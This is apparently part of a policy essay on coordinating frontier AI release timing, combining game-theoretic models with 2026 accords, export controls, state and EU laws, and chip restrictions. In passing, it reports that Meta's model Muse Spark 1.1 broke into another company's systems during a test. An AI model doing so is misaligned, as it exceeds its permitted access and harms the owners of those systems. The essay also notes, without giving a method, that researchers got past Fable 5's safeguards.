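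Under the weakest-link rule, groups that knew the threshold were highly successful, while groups that faced an uncertain one almost always failed. The payoffs alone don't explain the difference. If all ten members contribute 20 tokens, they are certain to reach any threshold in the wide range, and each gains €4 from the tokens, the same as when all contribute 15 to a known threshold. Everyone contributing 20 is also an equilibrium, since a member who gives one token less saves €0.45 but adds a one-in-eleven chance of losing €15.

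The difficulty comes from the number of equilibria. With a known threshold of 15, there are only two, at 15 and at 0. With the wide range, every common level from 10 to 20 is an equilibrium, as is 0, so the students had twelve to choose from and no obvious way to tell which one nine strangers would choose.

Under summation, uncertainty made no significant difference, although Barrett and Dannenberg had found in similar experiments that it did great damage. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the results differed because their students kept their pledges more often, or because players in the earlier studies had learned from the practice rounds to expect little of each other.

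Pledges helped under both rules, but more under the weakest-link rule. Students promised more than they might have if the promises had been binding, and they were more likely to keep their word when others had pledged similar amounts. But communication may help less in larger groups, and it can also do harm. Carlsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which two groups competed and talking within each group made the overall result less efficient. American labs that coordinate to stay ahead of Chinese ones may be in a similar position.

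The experiment suggests that labs need a specific number as much as they need goodwill. If they agreed to withhold any model that solves more than 80% of a named hacking test, each lab would know what to expect of the others, which it wouldn't if they only promised to act responsibly. The number could still be wrong, because labs can't be certain that any level of caution is enough, short of releasing nothing. The students in the experiment could be sure of safety by contributing everything.

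### Promises to match

A lab that is afraid of holding back alone can commit to hold back only if other labs do too. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) study players who each commit to a reaction function, a rule that sets the player's choice for every combination of the others' choices. The outcome must be consistent with every player's rule.

In the two-lab release game, each lab has four possible rules: always withhold, always release, match its rival, or do the opposite. Suppose having the market to oneself is worth 7, which makes the ordinary game a prisoner's dilemma. If both labs commit to matching, they either both withhold and get 0 or both release and get −3. If one lab switches to always releasing, both release, so it gets −3 and gains nothing. Two labs that would normally both release can therefore both withhold. Matching is also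 safe, because a lab that matches never withholds while its rival releases.

For weakest-link games with more players, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that each player promise to match the lowest level among the others. Where contributions add up, they recommend matching the others' average, rounded down. Suppose four labs make that second promise on a scale from 0 to 10, and a fifth stays at 0 whatever happens. If the four start at 10, the average of the others is 7.5 for each of them, so they drop to 7, and then to 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. This discourages free riding because the fifth lab no longer benefits from the others' restraint. But if the fifth lab doesn't care about losing that benefit, its refusal removes everyone else's safeguards too.

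These results assume that players expect the best of the consistent outcomes, although two labs that match each other could both release, which would be just as consistent. They also assume that promises are impossible to break. Gudmundsson and Hougaard have in mind smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold a deposit and pay it out automatically, and that nobody can alter afterwards. A lab's safety policy is a much weaker commitment. Anthropic, for example, can rewrite the document that contains its promise to match its competitors' safeguards.

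A contract can hold a deposit that a lab forfeits if it releases a model too early, though it can't prevent the release. In the game above, a deposit of slightly more than 2 would be enough. For a real frontier model, it might be billions of dollars. The contract also depends on someone reporting what has happened, which is easy for published weights and hard for a hosted model with weak filters.

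### Payments and help

Matching keeps labs at the same level but doesn't raise the level that the most reluctant one will accept. Suppose that at protection level *G*, another unit of protection is worth 10 − *G* to each of two labs. A unit of restraint costs a rich lab 4 and a poor lab 8. The rich lab wants a level of 6 and the poor lab wants 2, so they get 2 under the weakest-link rule, where the lower level applies to both. Their combined net benefit is highest at 4. Moving from 2 to 4 would leave the rich lab 6 better off and the poor lab 2 worse off, so the poor lab refuses. If the rich lab pays the poor lab 3 to move, both gain.

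Caparrós and Finus (2020) reach a similar conclusion about agreements between countries. Identical countries hardly need an agreement under the weakest-link rule. Countries that differ could gain from one, but it fails unless some countries pay others to take part. With payments, their differences can make cooperation easier.

Payments bring back free riding when several labs could make them. If there were three rich labs, each would benefit from the poor lab's extra restraint but prefer that another lab pay for it. The poor lab also has to keep to the agreement after taking the money.

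Help that lowers the poor lab's costs avoids the second problem. If the rich lab shares a safeguard that cuts the cost of restraint from 8 to 6, the poor lab will choose a level of 4 out of self-interest, without enforcement. But the help has to suit the recipient. A filter is of little use to a lab that publishes weights. Methods for removing dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with cyberattacks, would be more useful because their effects would survive publication better. Cheap safeguards also don't help if a lab releases early to win customers, since it would still lose those customers by waiting.

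### Inspection and penalties

Labs could also inspect one another, or let an outsider do it. Inspection helps most when a lab would hold back if it were sure that its rival was doing the same. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is withholding a model and a 40% chance that the rival is secretly preparing to release it. Suppose also that an inspector always clears an honest lab and catches three quarters of cheaters. A clean report then raises the chance that the rival is withholding to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), or about 86%. The table shows the lab's average payoffs in the two-lab game.

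| | Withhold | Release, if having the market alone is worth 4 | Release, if it is worth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | −2.40 | −1.80 | 0 |
| After a clean report | −0.86 | −1.29 | 1.29 |

At a value of 4, the game is an assurance game, and the report is enough to make withholding the better choice. At 7, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and the lab still does better by releasing, however much it trusts its rival, so only a penalty will change its decision. After the clean report, the penalty must exceed 2.14 if others are certain to notice the release, and 4.29 if they notice only half the time.

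An inspector therefore has to reassure labs that want to cooperate and make penalties effective against those that don't. To do either, it needs to see unreleased models, because hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

### The Frontier Model Forum and "Pacing the Frontier"

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could make safeguards easier to implement for the least prepared member, and it gives labs some of the information they need in an assurance game. But the agreement doesn't commit anyone to delay a release, and the labs that publish the strongest open weights are outside the Forum.

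In "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 petition, AI company employees asked the US government for a mechanism that doesn't exist yet. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety.

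The statement concerns development more than release, and it doesn't call for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support. Experts Nolan consulted said the labs wanted someone neutral who could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. This would give labs the information they need to cooperate in an assurance game and, if the rules were enforced, the penalties needed for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

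The statement signals intentions, as the students' pledges do, but most of its signatories don't control what their employers do. It is also easy to make a statement without acting on it. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

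The American government was reluctant to help. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, his statement describes an assurance game, in which the right response is to find out whether China would pause too. But he added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter, which suggests he also puts a very high value on being first.

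### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

The text asks each company for four layers of control. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it:

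- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", and ensure that it does not hack other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

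The accord covers release only by requiring that the controls continue while a model is in use. None of the four layers sets a test that a model must pass before release, a minimum delay, or a limit on open weights. A board committee that learned of a serious problem could hold a model back until the company fixed it, but that decision remains with the company.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Amazon makes the best American open-weight model. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign either, so the accord doesn't cover the labs that have recently determined when the public can download a given capability. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro five weeks after the signing. Chinese labs are unlikely to join soon, since Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

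A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves room for later laws. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Within a week he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). It is unclear whether this group will enforce the accord.

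Gan argues that the accord won't slow the AI race, because each lab can still put as much computing power into capability research as it likes. Audits might push labs to put more into safety, but in his model the labs respond by racing harder. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same increase in the safety share and a common rule on pace, it would be about 4%.

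The result is similar if audits make safety research more productive. With a 25% improvement, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63% if labs kept to their old pace. But labs speed up, so the probability falls only to 66%.

A voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold in Gan's model either. Each lab would speed up again, because a racing lab would accept a month's delay only for a much larger reduction in hazard than the labs would require as a group. Gan doesn't model how well auditors or board committees work, so good audits might achieve more than he allows for.

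Release can follow the same pattern. Suppose that in the two-lab game, having the market alone is worth 4 and each lab loses 5 from a release, but better safeguards reduce that loss to 3. A lab that releases alone now gains 1 instead of losing 1, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and both labs release. The released models are safer than they would have been, but they come out sooner.

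The accord could still help labs that want to cooperate. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might produce the kind of specific number that the students in Vienna needed. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so a lab can't be sure of finding out whether its rivals passed. Publishing the results would burden a lab far less than delaying a model, and it would make private audits more like mutual inspection.

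### Competition law

Regular meetings between rival labs carry a legal risk. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they sell. A joint decision to keep new models off the market could look like such an agreement.

Good intentions are a weak defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden its engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Paying a reluctant lab to wait would be even riskier. Makers of branded drugs have paid rivals to delay cheaper versions, and in 2013 the same court ruled that such deals can break competition law.

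The law leaves more room for technical cooperation. Gan points out that the Department of Justice assesses qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He would treat standards for safety and pace differently from agreements on price or output, but he doesn't claim to have shown that an exemption for labs would be harmless. He cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which has said that the accord's regular meetings may raise competition concerns.

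Agreements among rivals deserve suspicion because rivals can also agree to be less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over diesel exhaust. The carmakers had held technical meetings on cleaning systems and agreed not to compete by cleaning the exhaust better than the law required. AI labs that met to set a safety standard could likewise choose one that suited the least careful lab, and then treat it as a maximum.

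Labs can reduce the legal risk by agreeing only on how to test a model, having an independent evaluator handle confidential results, and each deciding alone whether to release. A lab that publishes its own policy also has a better defence than one that signs an agreement with its rivals. But these arrangements don't include penalties or payments, and a lab with a strong commercial reason to release would not hold back without them.

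## Government rules that bind the least cautious lab

A government can impose penalties, which the White House accord lacks and which rival labs can't safely agree on among themselves. It can also bind a lab that never agreed to anything, as long as the lab, its customers or its suppliers are within the government's reach.

In the availability-date formula, lab *i* reaches a capability in month *t*ᵢ and waits *d*ᵢ months before releasing it. A floor, such as a compulsory test or waiting period, sets a minimum for *d*ᵢ. A penalty lets the lab choose *d*ᵢ but gives it a reason to wait longer. A restriction on chips raises *t*ᵢ, so a permissive lab gets the capability later and can't release it until then.

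Suppose the three labs from the earlier example would all release at once if nobody stopped them. A and B are in one country, and C is in another.

| What A and B's government does | Lab A releases | Lab B releases | Lab C releases | Availability date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 7 | **Month 0** |
| Makes A and B wait 12 months | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 7 | **Month 7** |
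| Slows C by 5 months | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 12 | **Month 0** |
| Does both | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 12 | **Month 12** |

The floor delays the date by seven months, which is the country's lead over C. If A waited alone, the delay would be four months. But no rule for A and B can move the date past month 7. Slowing C has no effect by itself, because A has already released, but it can delay the date further once A and B are holding back. The United States tried both kinds of measure in 2026, although its floor was much shorter than 12 months.

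### The American framework of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told officials to develop secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that a developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets the model, and may help officials choose those partners. The public would get the model after the partners. The scheme was voluntary, and the order said it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

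Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). By 1 July it had lifted the controls. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide, but the government initially cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations.

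OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. The government approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

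Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know in October which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. Conner considers the result licensing in practice, because a company that declines to take part has seen what happened to Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, since the government acted after release and without an agreed threshold for danger.

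The delays were short. Anthropic's models were offline for about 19 days, and OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 to themselves for 12. The best open models were months behind and could not have caught up in that time, so the delays probably postponed availability by their full length. Delays this short may still be too brief to do much good. In Landolt and colleagues' model, defenders needed about 12 weeks with a new AI model before attackers got it just to draw roughly level. Under the order, the government gets the first 30 days, and how much the order helps other defenders depends on how long trusted partners then have the model.

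The framework's largest gap is that it apparently excludes open weights, whether American or Chinese. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign against proposals to restrict Chinese open models, led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. MacCarthy thinks the campaign won more than it should have. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, so the review would not cover it, even though nobody can recall published weights the way a company can switch off a closed model.

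Closing the gap would be legally difficult. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export law is hard to apply even to Anthropic's hosted models, because the Commerce Department has said that being able to obtain controlled information doesn't count as receiving it. A January 2025 rule created an export category for model weights but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes, exempted published ones. The department has since abolished the category. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees little legal room left for federal regulation of open weights. Courts have not settled whether publishing weights is speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections in case it is. An agency would probably also need new powers from Congress.

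### What European and state laws require

The European Union, California and New York have published rules in which they choose the models to cover mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rules start at | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | The same as California |
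| Before release | Assess and reduce severe risks, and under the code, report to the regulator | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Much the same, from January 2027 |
| Can the regulator stop a release? | It can restrict or withdraw a model | No | No |
| Open weights | Lighter duties, except for the most capable models | No exemption | No exemption |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

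Only the European rules come close to setting a minimum standard for releases. The code of practice is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act. Its signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable, though they make that judgement themselves. New York's legislature voted to forbid releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

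California requires large labs to follow their own published frameworks. This makes a lab's promises more believable, which should help in an assurance game, but it doesn't make a lax framework stricter. A lab could in principle include a clause that lets it loosen its safeguards after a rival's release, and then do so without breaking the law. OpenAI left its competitor clause out of the document it wrote for Californian and European law, perhaps because it doubted that regulators would accept one.

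The European code also has a competitor clause, which exempts signatories from its rules on protecting a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already free to download. The exemption is sensible for misuse by experts, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But it also means each new open model lowers the security the code requires of everyone else.

European law applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. This could give the EU unusual influence over open weights, because a lab can't publish a file for the rest of the world and keep it out of Europe. A lab that wants European customers would have to meet the EU's requirements before publishing anywhere. A lab with no European sales has less to lose by ignoring them. In 2024 Meta published the weights of its first Llama models that could interpret images,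 but refused to license them to people and companies based in the EU, citing uncertainty about European regulation. Anyone there who was willing to ignore the licence could still use a copy.

State legislators from California, New York and Illinois who sponsored frontier AI safety laws expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 2026), they asked the labs to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify.

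### Fines and bans

A fine changes a lab's decision only if it costs more than the lab gains by releasing early. Suppose a lab earns €10 billion a year, and releasing a model three months early would raise its revenue by 5% during those months. The early release would be worth €125 million. The largest European fine would be €300 million, so even a 50% chance of paying it would deter the lab. California's $1 million fine would make almost no difference, since even a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns that much in less than eighteen hours.

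A foreign lab may have no local revenue for a government to fine, so the government may have to act against the companies that distribute the lab's models. MacCarthy proposes that every advanced model, open or closed, undergo a safety assessment, and that the United States ban those that fail. The usual objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, since other people could still find copies. MacCarthy replies that most people get open models from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law.

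Both sides are partly right, because a ban affects some users more than others. In the earlier example, three quarters of the 800 would-be misusers who knew about an open model could get it running. If a ban cut that share to one quarter, the number would fall from 600 to 200, but those 200 would include most of the experts. A ban could therefore greatly reduce accidents and unskilled misuse while barely delaying when a serious hacker gets the capability.

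It would also affect the many American start-ups that use Chinese models lawfully. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to an essay in Lawfare, and more than 230 companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions.

### Slowing a lab by limiting its chips

Chip controls can reach a lab that no country's minimum standards cover, because nearly all labs want American-designed chips. For years Chinese companies got around the controls by renting chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict this too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a data centre anywhere in the world to have a licence for its chips if it supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American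 arms embargo. The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, decides each application separately. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

The limit is 12 million units of processing performance per data centre or group of linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, these chips would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for the EU's strictest rules. A Chinese lab could therefore still rent enough computing power to run its models for some customers, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly.

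Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The effect may be milder because the Bureau can grant licences. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

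A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed models when Moonshot published its weights. Suppose Moonshot's next model takes twelve months to make the progress that used to take six, while the closed labs keep their pace. That model would be about eight months behind at release.

The availability date might not move that far, because another lab could take Moonshot's place. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind in early December, and the chip rule doesn't slow Amazon. If Amazon stayed that far behind, people who wanted open weights would wait about four months longer for each capability, instead of six. The American government would have delayed the Chinese labs, but the date would then depend on an American lab whose open models the government's own framework apparently doesn't review.

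Labs can also make do with fewer chips. Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. The Business Times reports that the delay was partly due to American labs' better safeguards against distillation, and that the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. But on 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

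A chip shortage could even make a lab more permissive. A lab that can't serve all its customers, as Moonshot couldn't in July, has more reason to publish its weights. The rule would then raise *t*ᵢ but reduce *d*ᵢ.

Chip controls are also indiscriminate. A safety test can block a model with dangerous hacking skills while allowing a good translation model, but a lack of chips delays both. Some of the harm falls on people outside the dispute, such as developers in South-East Asia who build on Chinese open models. The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although chips for American companies there are exempt if the sender reports the shipment.

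### The objection that rules protect incumbents

Established labs can often afford compliance costs that would ruin a newcomer. If testing a model cost €20 million, a lab with €10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on testing, while a lab with €50 million would spend 40%. Rules that keep open models off the market would also leave customers with fewer companies to rent from. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and for dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims.

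Secret rules also create a risk of favouritism. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor, perhaps a company in which the president's family had invested. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it forced the company to withdraw its models, so outsiders could not easily tell whether safety was the real reason.

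Some of the 2026 rules support the objection better than others. The American framework applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest closed labs, but not to their open competitors. California's strictest duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The chip rule supports the objection better, because it directly slows American labs' rivals, and Anthropic had campaigned for tighter chip controls. It may also make computing power cheaper for American labs. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7% in November, to $7.19 an hour.

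Exempting small companies answers the objection about the expense of testing, but it weakens the minimum standard, because weights from a start-up with no revenue spread as far as weights from Google. A rule meant to bind the least cautious lab therefore has to depend on what a model can do rather than on the size of the company. Governments could still spare small labs the expense by paying for the tests themselves.

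National rules can also favour foreign competitors. RANE warns that limiting the release of American models could help Chinese rivals sell theirs, and an article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese open models. If so, strict minimum standards in one country would shift users to labs elsewhere, and more people would depend on whatever safeguards those labs choose.

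### China's plans for safety standards

The Chinese government can bind the labs that American minimum standards don't cover. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the next day.

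China's rules for AI services offered to its own public, in force since 2023, don't cover models that a company offers only abroad. The new standards would affect global availability if they required a test before a lab published weights. In the three-lab example, if A and B were already waiting a year, C's government would need to make C wait only five months to keep the availability date at month 12. Standards that covered only hosted services, or that labs could ignore, would leave the date at month 7.

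China also has commercial reasons to let its companies keep releasing open models, which have won them users around the world. MacCarthy suggests using access to the American market as an incentive. If the United States required a safety assessment for every model entering its market, Chinese labs would have a reason to comply and their government would have a reason to negotiate. By exempting open weights, the United States gives up that leverage. If both countries set minimum safety requirements that covered open weights, the availability date would depend on the most capable lab outside the two countries, which is probably further behind than Moonshot is now.
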